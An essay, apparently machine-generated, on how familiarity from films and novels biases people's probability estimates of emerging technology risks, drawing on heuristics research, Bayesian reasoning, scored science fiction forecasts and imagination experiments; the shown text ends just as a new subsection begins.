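# How Familiarity from Fiction Distorts Probability Judgments about Emerging Technology Risks

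## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Novels and films often show the public a technology's dangers before the technology is in use. Many people first encountered genetic engineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence through fiction. Psychologists who study judgment have reason to expect that such stories affect how likely people think the dangers are, but it is not obvious whether they raise or lower these estimates.

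Suppose a pollster asks two people how likely it is that an engineered virus will escape from a laboratory and kill a million people within twenty years. Both have seen the same film about such an escape, and neither has thought about real laboratories. One answers 30%, because the film comes to mind immediately and its plot seemed plausible. The other answers 0.01%, because the scenario is the plot of a film and he believes such things don't happen.

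Each has stated a *credence*, the probability a person gives to a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Fictional salience* is how readily a fictional portrayal of an event comes to mind, and the film is equally salient for both. Suppose the evidence on laboratory safety supports a figure of 0.02. The credence of 0.3 then shows *inflation*, meaning that something has pushed it above what the evidence warrants, and the credence of 0.0001 shows *deflation*, meaning that something has pushed it below. So we can't tell just from a film's salience whether a viewer will err, or in which direction.

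Quick judgments like these usually rest on heuristics, rules of thumb that give a good enough answer with little effort but go wrong in predictable ways. People who use the *availability heuristic* judge how likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky notes that more English words have R as their third letter than as their first, but most people guess the opposite because words like "rope" are easier to think of than words like "park". People who use the *representativeness heuristic* judge probability by resemblance. On hearing that a man is shy and tidy, they guess that he is a librarian rather than a salesman, although there are far more salesmen. People who use the *absurdity heuristic* reject claims that are unlike anything they regard as normal. Someone who has seen fish only in tanks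 may laugh at the idea of a fish that walks on land, although mudskippers do.

The pollster's first respondent relied on availability and the second on absurdity. Either could have relied on representativeness, since an escaped virus resembles both a typical disaster and a typical film plot. Viewers can also make a cruder mistake, called generalization from fictional evidence, by treating the events in a story as observed cases.

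Stories are also detailed, which matters for probability. Under the *conjunction rule*, two things together can never be more probable than either alone: p(A and B) ≤ p(A). People easily break this rule. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which 88 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had campaigned on social justice. 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Professional forecasters made the same mistake. One group rated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group rated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension, and gave significantly higher figures.

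A film plot is a long conjunction, meaning that every step must happen for the plot to come true. If it has five steps, and each has a probability of 0.8 given the steps before it, the whole plot has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. A danger can usually arise by several routes. If there are seven independent routes, each with a probability of 0.1, the probability that at least one leads to disaster is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 0.52. Yudkowsky notes that people tend to overestimate the probability that all of several events will happen and underestimate the probability that at least one will. Someone could therefore overestimate the probability of a disaster happening as it does in a film while underestimating the probability of it happening by any route.

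### When a shift in belief counts as a distortion

Suppose a viewer's credence in the laboratory escape rises from 0.001 to 0.01 after the film. If the evidence warrants 0.02, the film has moved this viewer closer to the truth. Films sometimes carry accurate information, and even a silly one may make people consider a danger for the first time. Researchers therefore need a standard for judging whether a shift is a distortion, and they have used three: a control group, an estimate from experts or base rates, and the later course of events.

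In an experiment with a control group, the researcher randomly assigns people to see the film or not and compares their credences afterwards. Random assignment makes the groups alike, so the film caused any reliable difference between them. Psychologists call a change in beliefs or attitudes that a story causes *narrative persuasion*, and this kind of experiment is the best way to detect it. But the experiment doesn't show which group is nearer the truth. If viewers say 0.05 and non-viewers say 0.01, either the film made the viewers' credence too high or it corrected one that was too low.

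Checking whether a probability judgment is accurate requires an outside estimate to compare it with. The most solid kind is a *base rate*, which is how often an event has happened in comparable cases. For example, about 1 in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir is first filled (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*). A technology that hardly exists has no such record, so experts have to work from theory. They often use a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a system could fail, and have to make judgments at every branch.

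Expert judgment can be poor. When Slovic and colleagues left major branches off a fault tree for a car that will not start, students barely noticed the omission, and professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did little better. In another study they describe, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges did. So a difference between public and expert estimates may be partly the experts' error. Such a difference also does not show that fiction had any effect, since people can be wrong about a virus for many reasons.

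A single outcome is weak evidence about whether a single credence was right. If the virus never escapes, that doesn't make a credence of 0.3 wrong, because events with a probability of 0.3 usually don't happen. Outcomes become informative over many judgments, when they can be used to test *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Slovic and colleagues report one such test, in which people said which of two causes of death was more frequent and gave odds that they were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right about 99% of the time, but they were right 73% of the time. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time.

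Judging a risk by its outcome also misleads in two ways. First, people who know how things turned out overestimate how predictable it was. Yudkowsky describes an experiment based on a legal case about a drawbridge. Of the participants who knew only what the city had known beforehand, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions. Of those who also knew that the flood had come, 57% thought it had been so likely that the city was negligent. Second, warnings can prevent the harm they describe. If a frightening film leads to stricter laboratories and no virus escapes, that does not prove the fear was excessive.

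### Probability and the things measured in its place

Many studies of fiction and risk measure responses other than probability judgments: how bad people think the event would be (severity), how much it horrifies them (dread), how much it worries them (concern), or whether they think the government should restrict the technology (policy support). These responses are distinct, but they often rise and fall together, partly because of the affect heuristic, the habit of judging risks and benefits from an overall good or bad feeling.

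A person can think an accident unlikely and still have a strong reason to want regulation. Someone who gives a credence of 0.001 to an accident that would kill a million people expects, on average, 1,000 deaths. Someone who gives 0.5 to an accident that would kill 100 expects 50. The first person has the better reason to want regulation, despite having the lower credence. A film that made an accident look more terrible could therefore raise support for a ban without changing any viewer's credence. A researcher who measured only policy support would then report an effect on "risk perception", and a reader could easily take this to mean that viewers thought the accident more likely.

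*Learning From Fiction* (2009), an article on nanotechnology and biotechnology, argues that fiction can affect which developments people think are likely, how much weight they give to risks and benefits, and which outcomes they want. It treats these as distinct influences on support for regulation and funding. A study that finds a change in support therefore does not show which of the three changed.

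Concern is the most common substitute for a measure of judged probability. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) cites a survey in which 33% of Americans who often get local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their families, against 10% of those who rarely get it. These figures don't show how accurately either group judged the risk, because someone can know the exact burglary rate and still be extremely concerned. The survey also had no control group, so the difference may arise because worried people seek out crime news.

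The wording of a direct question about probability can change the answer. When researchers asked people how many of every 100,000 influenza patients die, the mean answer was 393. When they told other people that 80 million catch influenza in a normal year and asked how many of them die, the mean answer was 4,800, or 6 per 100,000. Slovic and colleagues point out that the wording alone changed the estimate by a factor of more than 60. Two surveys can therefore differ by that much even if films had no effect on the answers.

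### The yardsticks at work: judged causes of death

Causes of death make a good test case because official statistics supply a base rate for each. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) chose 41 causes, from botulism to heart disease. They asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, which of two causes was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely it was. Another 74 students estimated yearly deaths directly. Participants were judging probability or frequency, and did not have to rate how frightening each cause was.

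People could usually pick the more common of two causes of death when it was at least twice as common as the other, but they made large errors. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents together, yet only 20% of the students chose stroke. Most students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which killed 20 times as many.

Lichtenstein and colleagues distinguished two biases in how people estimate the frequency of causes of death. First, people generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Students who were told, as a reference point, that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year estimated 379 deaths from botulism (the true figure was 2) and 25,900 from heart disease (the true figure was 738,000). Second, people judged particular causes too high or too low compared with other causes of about the same true frequency. Their estimates were relatively high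 for botulism, tornadoes, floods and homicide, and relatively low for asthma, diabetes and stroke.

Whether people overestimate or underestimate homicide depends on what their estimates are compared with. The same students put it at about 8,400 deaths a year, less than half the true figure of nearly 18,900. But their estimate was also about twice what the general flattening would predict for a cause that common, which is why homicide appears among the overestimated causes. Many retellings omit that it was overestimated only in this relative sense.

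Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that availability explained why people misjudged these causes of death, so they went through half a year of the local newspaper. Homicide was 23% less frequent than suicide, but the paper reported it 9.6 times as often and gave it 15 times the space. In 1979, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic extended this work to two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but both papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. Slovic and colleagues report that the correlation between people's estimates of deaths and the deaths reported in the newspapers was about .70. With true frequency held constant, it rose to .89 for one paper and .85 for the other, so the tendency of common causes to get both more coverage and higher estimates does not fully explain the correlation.

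The statistics could show that people were wrong, and the newspaper counts could show that their errors resembled the coverage. Without a control group, neither could show that the coverage caused the errors. Slovic and colleagues acknowledged this, noting that editors may print what readers already think important. The 1978 paper lists films and books among the sources of indirect experience with death, and the 1980 paper suggests that a vivid film such as *Jaws* could seriously distort judgments of risk. But the role of fiction remained a conjecture, because the newspaper counts measured only news.

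The bias in the coverage has persisted. Our World in Data found that in 2023, heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of American deaths from 15 selected causes but 7% of the coverage in three large news outlets. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage.

The evidence that people's judgments are biased toward dramatic causes of death looks much weaker than the evidence for that bias in media coverage. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the 1978 estimates together with data from two later studies, one German and one Swiss, that Pachur co-wrote. Pachur ranked each cause by true frequency, media coverage and judged frequency, then tested whether dramatic causes ranked higher than their true frequency warranted. Dramatic causes ranked too high in media coverage in all three datasets, but in people's judgments only in the 1978 data, where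 the evidence favoured an effect by about 8 to 1. In each later dataset, the evidence favoured no effect by between 4 and 5 to 1. Across the three datasets, the deaths people could recall among their family and acquaintances predicted their estimates much better than media coverage did.

The two later samples were small (45 and 85 people), and people can rank risks correctly while misjudging their size. Still, the result weakens the simple account in which whatever comes to mind raises credence. Pachur suggests that people consider where a remembered case came from and discount sources they think are unrepresentative. The Swiss study counted films and novels among the media from which people recalled deaths. If Pachur is right, a film could have great fictional salience without changing its viewers' credences.

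The finding may not apply to new technologies. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the biases they found might be even stronger for hazards without adequate statistics. Pachur's respondents could also disregard the media because they had better evidence from relatives and neighbours who had died of strokes or in car crashes. People have no such evidence for a technology that does not exist yet. They might then rely on fiction or continue to discount it, and data on strokes and tornadoes cannot show which.

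## How much a story can count as evidence

When people have no experience of a technology, a film may supply most of what they know about it. Whether the film should change their probability estimates depends on why its events were included. Unlike accidents in the historical record, which are there because they happened, an accident in a screenplay is there because a writer thought of it and expected it to hold an audience.

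Yudkowsky coined the term *generalization from fictional evidence* in a 2003 talk and argued against the practice in a 2007 essay. LessWrong, the discussion site that hosts the essay, describes the contents of a story as "statements invented and selected for the purpose of writing fiction". Nobody observed the invented events, and selecting them for a story makes them a skewed sample even of the events a writer could have imagined.

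### Why a plot is not a forecast

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the fact that a novelist has to specify events that a forecaster can leave uncertain. A forecaster asked about an escaped virus can give a 60% chance that the laboratory contains it, a 30% chance of a local outbreak and a 10% chance of something worse, and can admit to not knowing how it would spread. A novelist can make the characters ignorant but still has to choose how the virus gets out, such as through a torn glove or a bribed guard, which city it happens in and who notices. The reader sees one possible future, with no indication of how probable it is.

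Under the conjunction rule, each added detail makes a story less likely to match the real future, even as it makes the story easier to picture. Viewers who refer to "something like *The Matrix*" are combining many assumptions about what machines will want, what they will be able to do and how people will resist them, but the title makes these sound like a single possibility.

A familiar story also tends to determine which question people ask. A technology could develop in a vast number of ways, and most of a forecaster's work is narrowing these down to a few that deserve attention. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely scenarios and one of them is true. One "bit" of evidence doubles the odds on a scenario. Ten bits bring one scenario up to about even odds against all the others together, and four more make it 94% probable. Someone who starts by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*, yes or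 no?" has skipped the ten bits needed to reach even odds and is arguing about the last four. People who start from *The Terminator* soon discuss who would win a war against robots, and may never ask what other kinds of machine engineers could build.

People sometimes remember events in a story as if they were historical cases, even though hardly anyone believes that a science fiction film is true. The *Terminator* films put a nuclear war on 29 August 1997, and viewers did not take shelter that day. But when Yudkowsky raised the idea of building a very intelligent machine, people would object that this had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, much as they might cite a war in a distant country. Yudkowsky once did the same. Someone had argued that brain implants would not add much to intelligence, because a character with implants in a Vernor Vinge novel was not very powerful. Yudkowsky replied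 that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that neither the character nor the hardware existed and that the character's limited power was Vinge's choice.

The points about single paths and added details follow from logic, so they hold for any story. The point about memory comes from observing conversations in which nobody stated a probability. A person who mentions *The Terminator* may be treating it as a precedent or just using a well-known name for a worry they hold for other reasons, and it takes an experiment to tell which.

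### Which futures make good stories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a related problem, which he called *good-story bias*, in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. If films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people will overrate scenarios that make good stories, because these feel familiar, and underrate those that do not. For example, films rarely show humanity dying out suddenly, without warning and with nothing to take its place, because that would be dull to watch. Yet such an extinction could be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots.

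Bostrom's remedy is to raise one's credence in boring scenarios and lower it in exciting ones. This moves probability from some dangers to others, and Bostrom thought it might also raise the total risk. In exciting scenarios the heroes usually win and humanity survives, so shifting probability from that ending to a quiet extinction raises one's credence in extinction.

Bostrom's argument depends on fiction shaping people's intuitions, but he offered no experiment showing that it does. He called the evidence on how people misjudge risks ambiguous. One study he cited found that the public overestimated many everyday health risks, while another found the available data consistent with largely rational estimates. He also warned that a proven bias in how people judge personal risks might not apply to how they judge the risk of human extinction.

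The most useful list of what storytelling does to the future comes from the physicist and science fiction writer John Cramer, in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No. 8* (1990), a newsletter about nanotechnology. The economist Robin Hanson later took it up in a blog post on the biases of science fiction, which the LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* index dates to December 2006. Cramer's points are these:

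- A story needs conflict, and a technology that is too powerful spoils the suspense.
- The future has to look enough like the present for readers to follow it, so most stories extend existing trends and include few radical changes.
- A story follows a handful of characters, though thousands of people drive a real technological revolution.
- Characters cannot be much more intelligent than their author, which is a handicap if the technology raises intelligence.

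Cramer showed how novelists had worked around these limits. In Leo Frankowski's *Copernick's Rebellion*, two clever men control all the advanced genetic engineering, so the author avoids most of the complications of a real revolution. Vinge expected technological change to run out of control within decades, but the characters in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* are in suspended animation when it does, so he never has to describe it. Cramer concluded that a realistic account of nanotechnology's course would probably make a poor story and that readers should not expect fiction to predict it. He knew of no writer who had foreseen AIDS or the opening of the Iron Curtain, though countless stories had been set after a nuclear war that never came.

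These pressures distort in different directions. The need for conflict fills fiction with disasters, while the need for suspense and a recognisable world can make the technology weaker, and the changes smaller, than they would be in reality. A reader could therefore overestimate the chance that a technology will cause a catastrophe and underestimate the chance that it will transform ordinary life.

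Fiction may also mislead people about causes. *Biases Of Fiction*, another post on Hanson's blog, summarises a guide for writers that tells them not to let accidents settle the outcome. Events in stories depend more on people's motives and plans than they do in life, and less on chance and large social forces. Someone who expected the same of a laboratory might overestimate the risk of sabotage and underestimate the risk from a worn seal that nobody checked. Cramer relied on his knowledge of the genre, and the post relied on advice to writers. Neither counted plots, so they don't show how large these biases are.

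### What a portrayal is worth

Under Bayes' rule, the odds on a claim after seeing evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that a certain harm will happen, and the evidence is that fiction portrays it.

If 20 of 1,000 conceivable harms from new technologies will happen, each harm has a 2% probability before we consider fiction, or odds of 20 to 980. If fiction portrays 60% of the harms that will happen and 40% of those that will not, it portrays 12 of the first group and 392 of the second. A harm that appears in fiction therefore has a probability of 12 in 404, or about 3%. Its appearance there multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 60/40, or 1.5.

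Suppose instead that writers prefer far-fetched dangers, so fiction portrays 30% of the harms that will happen and 60% of those that will not. The ratio is then 0.5. Fiction covers 6 real dangers and 588 false ones, so the probability that a portrayed harm will happen falls to about 1%.

| How writers choose | Real dangers portrayed | False dangers portrayed | Probability if portrayed | Probability if not portrayed |
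|---|---|---|---|---|
| They favour real dangers (60% against 40%) | 12 of 20 | 392 of 980 | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| They favour false dangers (30% against 60%) | 6 of 20 | 588 of 980 | 1.0% | 3.4% |

These figures are invented, but they show that the same film can justify raising or lowering a credence, depending on how writers select plots. If writers portray real and false dangers equally often, the ratio is 1 and the film is not evidence either way. As the last column shows, if writers avoid real dangers, a harm that never appears in fiction deserves more credence than one that does.

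Several things could push the ratio above 1. Some writers follow the science and choose dangers that worry scientists. Engineers also build things they have seen in fiction. Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert trace the mobile phone and 3D printing to *Star Trek* in *What fiction does within and outside technoscience* (2026). If fiction helps bring about a technology, that technology's harms will also have appeared in fiction more often than chance would predict.

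Other factors lower the ratio towards 1 or below it. Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert point out that science fiction writers often use a technology as a metaphor for a present injustice or fear, or to entertain. A novel about rebellious robots may be about how employers treat workers. In that case, its author had no reason to ask whether robots could rebel, so the rebellion is no evidence that they will.

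The arithmetic also limits how much a film can reasonably change anyone's estimate. Of the two people whom a pollster asked about an engineered virus, one answered 30% when the evidence supported a credence of 2%. For the film to justify that rise, fiction would have to portray real dangers 21 times as often as false ones, which is possible only if fewer than 1 in 20 false dangers ever appear in fiction. The other person answered 0.01%. To justify that fall, fiction would have to portray false dangers about 200 times as often as real ones. Given how many disasters writers have imagined, neither ratio seems plausible. Modest ratios like those in the table seem more realistic, and they barely change a credence of 2%.

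Repetition can make weak evidence look strong. If ten films each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and were independent, together they would multiply the odds by about 58 and raise a credence from 2% to 54%. But screenwriters can borrow ideas from earlier films, and if nine of the ten took the idea from the first, the ten provide little more evidence than one. A viewer who has already read the research behind a film also double-counts that research by treating the film as new evidence.

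Good-story bias fits into this account. Bostrom's correction for it reverses the effect a film has already had on someone's intuitions, rather than applying Bayes' rule to the film. If the film is no evidence either way, the viewer should return to the credence they would have had without it. They should go lower only if they have reason to think that writers avoid real dangers.

### One plot and many routes

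Even if a film provides a little evidence of a danger, viewers can treat it as evidence for the film's particular plot, when the danger could also arise in other ways. Checking the plot one step at a time does not reveal this mistake. If there are seven steps, each with a probability of 70% given the steps before it, a viewer may find each one plausible, but the whole plot has a probability of 0.7⁷, or about 8%.

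Checking routes one at a time misleads in the other direction, by making disaster seem less likely than it is. If seven independent routes to the same number of deaths each have a probability of 5%, a viewer could dismiss every one as unlikely, but the probability that at least one leads to disaster is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Without independence, the figure could range from 5%, if the routes all led to disaster together or not at all, to 35%, if no two could happen together.

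Refuting the film's scenario therefore doesn't rule out the danger. If the film shows one of the seven routes and an expert proves that route impossible, the other six still give a probability of about 26%, so a listener may be wrong to stop worrying.

Governments can make the same mistake when they spend money. Yudkowsky cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained before and after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 that the United States was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot" terrorism at the expense of emergency services that could respond to any disaster. Yudkowsky also suggests that people might pay more to prevent a nanotechnology attack by a named country than to defend against one from anywhere, though the broader defence would be more useful. Both examples are about spending, which need not reflect how probable people think a threat is.

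A reassuring story has the same weakness as a frightening one. Suppose an official says that a technology is safe because it has five safeguards, and that disaster follows if any of them fails. If each has a 90% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 59%. Each safeguard added to the list makes it sound more comforting but is also another way for things to go wrong.

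Storytellers have little reason to present dangers as lists of alternatives, because a film that gave seven routes to disaster equal time would lack a single plot. Yudkowsky quotes the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who observed that lawyers summing up a case also avoid arguing that any of several things could have happened, although that is more probable than one connected account.

### What fiction can add

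The case for learning from fiction starts with a limit of Bayes' rule, which covers how to adjust credence in a hypothesis but not where to get hypotheses. Someone who has never thought of a danger cannot adjust their credence in it. *Learning from counterfactuals* describes how fiction can expose readers to ideas they had not considered, which the writer Wei Dai named "fictional insight." This is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, because a novel can suggest a danger to investigate, but the evidence has to come from the investigation.

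Reading widely may also keep any one story from having too much influence on people's expectations. Someone who has read about a hundred different futures is less likely to assume that the real one will be the present with new gadgets, or to treat one famous film as the only alternative. The benefit depends on variety, since a hundred novels about robot uprisings would mostly reinforce a single picture.

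A reader's comment below *Learning from counterfactuals* goes further and suggests treating fictional evidence like real evidence, as long as one is clear what it is evidence of. On that view, a novel about an epidemic is evidence about its author. If the author is a virologist who tried to get the details right, the novel shows what a virologist finds plausible, which has some value as evidence. Hanson, in *The Economics of Science Fiction*, describes a community around "hard" science fiction, the small part of the genre whose authors try to stay realistic. He notes that its members try to make projections that fit the best understanding of the world, while academics hardly discuss the distant future.

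Some economists have rated science fiction's forecasts highly. Econlib (2006) quotes the economic historian Robert Fogel's memories of Simon Kuznets, a pioneer in measuring national income. Kuznets said that economists had declared in 1850, and again at the end of the nineteenth century, that progress was too fast to continue, and that science fiction writers had come closest to an accurate forecast. This evidence is a recollection rather than a count of correct and incorrect forecasts. It also concerns growth, and writers who like dramatic progress will seem accurate in any century when progress is rapid.

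### How well science fiction writers predict

For a better test, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked the firm Arb Research to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction, not because they were known for accuracy. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and judged whether each prediction had come true. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports the results for predictions that looked 30 years or more ahead. The table leaves out ambiguous cases, and its column on economic and cultural effects is the total minus the predictions about technology alone.

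| Writer | All predictions correct | What technology could do | Its effects on the economy or culture | Hardest predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke predicted in 1949 that robot explorers would be dotted all over Mars by about 1983. Karnofsky found Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein poor. Leech (2022) concludes in Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, that the three "weren't great,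 but weren't terrible either".

These scores are hard to turn into a likelihood ratio because nobody knows how often equally bold claims by other people come true. If 20% of such claims come true in general, a score of 44% implies that a prediction by one of these writers multiplied the odds by about 3, but if 44% come true in general, the prediction didn't change the odds. Karnofsky's nearest comparison is *The Year 2000*, a work of professional futurism by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, whose forecasts were about 45% accurate. That suggests the novelists did about as well as the professionals, though the two sets of predictions may have differed in difficulty. Karnofsky also disagreed with several of the scores.

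A more serious limit of the record, for anyone interested in stories, is that Arb left out fiction. It scored what the writers said when they were trying to be right. Their novels, which also needed heroes and suspense, could be far less accurate. Asimov did not regard his stories as prophecy. His story "Everest" predicted that nobody would climb the mountain, and Big Issue, a British magazine, recalls that it came out seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had done so.

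The scores also don't measure how well the three writers judged dangers. They gave no probabilities, so nobody can test their calibration, and most of the published examples are about inventions, not disasters. Although knowledgeable, all three writers were worse at predicting how technology would affect the economy and culture (35% for the three combined) than what it could do (51%). That gap may matter for risk, because the harm a technology does often depends on how people use it and how institutions respond.

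### Stories in technology assessment

Even so, institutions have long used science fiction writers. According to Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert, Asimov, Clarke and Ray Bradbury took part in military scenario workshops and in futurist sessions at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the American military. More recently, researchers have brought fiction into technology assessment, which studies a technology's likely effects on society to inform decisions about it.

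In *Seven science fictional affordances for technology assessment*, Eschrich, Finn and Wylie (2026) defend a method they developed at Arizona State University. They put novelists and artists in small teams with engineers, policy experts and other specialists. Each team starts with a workshop and produces stories, pictures and essays about one technology. Federal agencies have paid for collections on space exploration, solar power and the storage of nuclear waste.

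The method addresses some of Yudkowsky's objections, because the experts can correct a writer's mistakes and each book contains several futures. In a book on solar power, four teams each imagined a different American city. The Chicago story deals with the lack of winter sun, while the Portland story is about a housing shortage and illegal off-grid generators. The stories can also include consequences that an engineering model would leave out. In one set in Detroit, a homeowners' association moves to evict a sick woman because she has used the space above her home, meant partly for solar panels, to shelter migratory birds. A reader can ask who would control the space above people's homes without believing that this particular eviction will happen.

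But each of the four stories follows only one path. They don't show how probable any of the futures is, and they may leave out the likely ones. Eschrich and colleagues describe the stories as "not predictive but rather provocative", and acknowledge that their contributors over-represent universities and the better off.

Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has presented AI as the technology people always wanted and pointed out that it had long been a subject of science fiction. They object that such remarks ignore what the stories were about and treat the machines in them as a predicted future. A long history in fiction shows that writers and readers found the idea interesting, but it is weak evidence that the technology will arrive and weaker evidence about whether it will be safe.

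Nobody can yet say whether the Arizona method improves people's judgment of risk. Eschrich and colleagues did not set out to measure its effects on readers or policy, and they report no probability estimates from participants before or after they took part. In a trial, researchers could ask participants to estimate the probability of particular harms, give some the stories and others a plain list of the same possibilities, and then ask again.

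## Experiments on imagining and recalling events

Since the 1970s, psychologists have run simpler experiments in which they ask people to imagine an event, without the help of a film or novel, and then judge how likely it is. If imagining an event is enough to make it seem more likely, a film that supplies the images could have the same effect.

### Imagining an election, an arrest and a cable service

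*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his victory as more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would reach a major bowl game, the reward for a successful year. But which season they imagined made no difference to their predictions of the team's record.

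Carroll measured expectations, not hopes or fears. But the election experiment compared people who imagined opposite outcomes, so it doesn't show how much imagining changed either group's expectations. The result for the season's record also suggests that imagining an outcome does not affect every judgment related to it.

In 1982, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter tested the effect of imagining events in people's own lives. Participants who imagined winning a contest or getting arrested later thought the event more likely to happen to them than a control group did. To test behaviour, the researchers told some homeowners about the features of a cable television service and asked others to imagine using it. *The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination* (Rivadulla-Duró, 2025) reports that when the homeowners could subscribe weeks later, 47.4% of those who had imagined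 using the service signed up, compared with 19.5% of the others.

That is a large effect, but a decision to buy something is not a probability judgment. Imagining an evening in front of the television may simply have made the service more attractive.

Later researchers found similar effects with other events. People who imagined a car accident thought they were more likely to be in one, and people who imagined doing something harmful thought they were more likely to do it. These conceptual replications, which test the same idea with a different event or procedure, suggest that the effect is not limited to elections or contests. They are a weaker check than exact repetitions, though, because a researcher who finds no effect can blame the new procedure and leave the result unpublished.

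### When an event is hard to picture

*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) tested what happens when people struggle to imagine an event. Students read about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Its symptoms were either easy to picture (low energy, muscle aches and severe headaches) or hard to picture (a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver). Some students only read the description, while others also tried to imagine having the disease. All of them then rated how likely they were to catch it.

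Students who imagined the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who only read about those symptoms. Those who tried to imagine the hard symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it than those who only read about them. Headaches are more common than inflamed livers, so students' knowledge of illness could explain a difference between the easy and hard versions, but it can't explain why imagining the same symptoms changed the ratings.

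Judgments based on memory also depend on how easily examples come to mind. Kitzmann and Mistele's *The Availability Heuristic* describes an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which people heard a list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. People asked to recall the names remembered an average of 12.3 famous ones and 8.4 less famous ones. When a different group judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

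That experiment's result has two possible explanations, because the famous names came to mind more easily and people also remembered more of them. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues separated the two in 1991 by asking people to recall either 6 or 12 occasions when they had been assertive. Those who recalled 12 rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled 6, a result known as the *ease-of-retrieval effect*. Most people struggle to find more than about eight examples, and the group asked for 12 seem to have taken this difficulty as a sign that they were not very assertive.

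The ease-of-retrieval effect has held up fairly well. Evan Weingarten and Wesley Hutchinson pooled 263 studies of it in 2018 and found a medium-sized average effect, along with signs that journals had favoured positive results, which could account for up to a third of the effect. Feelings of ease explained only a third to a half of the effect, so something else must also contribute. Many of the studies measured attitudes or self-descriptions, not probabilities.

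Films change which dangers are easy to picture. Someone who has seen coughing passengers and soldiers at a roadblock on screen can easily imagine a virus escaping from a laboratory. Few films show a chemical that raises cancer rates by 1% over forty years, and someone who tries to imagine that may picture only a graph. If the result from the invented disease carries over, trying to imagine these dangers would make the virus's escape seem more likely and the chemical's harm less likely, even if the evidence for both were equally strong. People would then deflate the chemical's risk because it is hard to picture, not because it seems absurd.

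The same reasoning suggests that warning about a danger by listing the ways it could happen can backfire. A person asked to think of twelve ways for a virus to escape may find the last few so hard that they end up less worried than someone asked for three. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found a related problem in 13 experiments on risky outcomes with several possible causes. People judged an outcome less likely when they learned the probability of each pathway to it, which is necessarily lower than the probability of the outcome itself. A film avoids both problems by showing one route and giving no probability for it.

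It is less clear whether people make allowances when a film has made a danger easy to picture. Rivadulla-Duró argues that they do not, because people who judge by ease do not separate what they have imagined from what they have seen. Another of Schwarz's experiments suggests that they sometimes can. The researchers played music while people recalled examples and told them that it would make recall easier or harder. People who could attribute the ease or difficulty to the music stopped basing their judgments on how easy recall felt. A viewer who thinks "I can only picture this because of that film" might discount the ease in the same way. Pachur suggests that people discount unrepresentative sources, which would have a similar result.

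### Imagined futures and altered pasts

Viewers often see a popular fictional danger many times, in sequels, trailers and imitations. Two experiments from the same Harvard laboratory tested the effect of repeatedly imagining an event and had opposite results.

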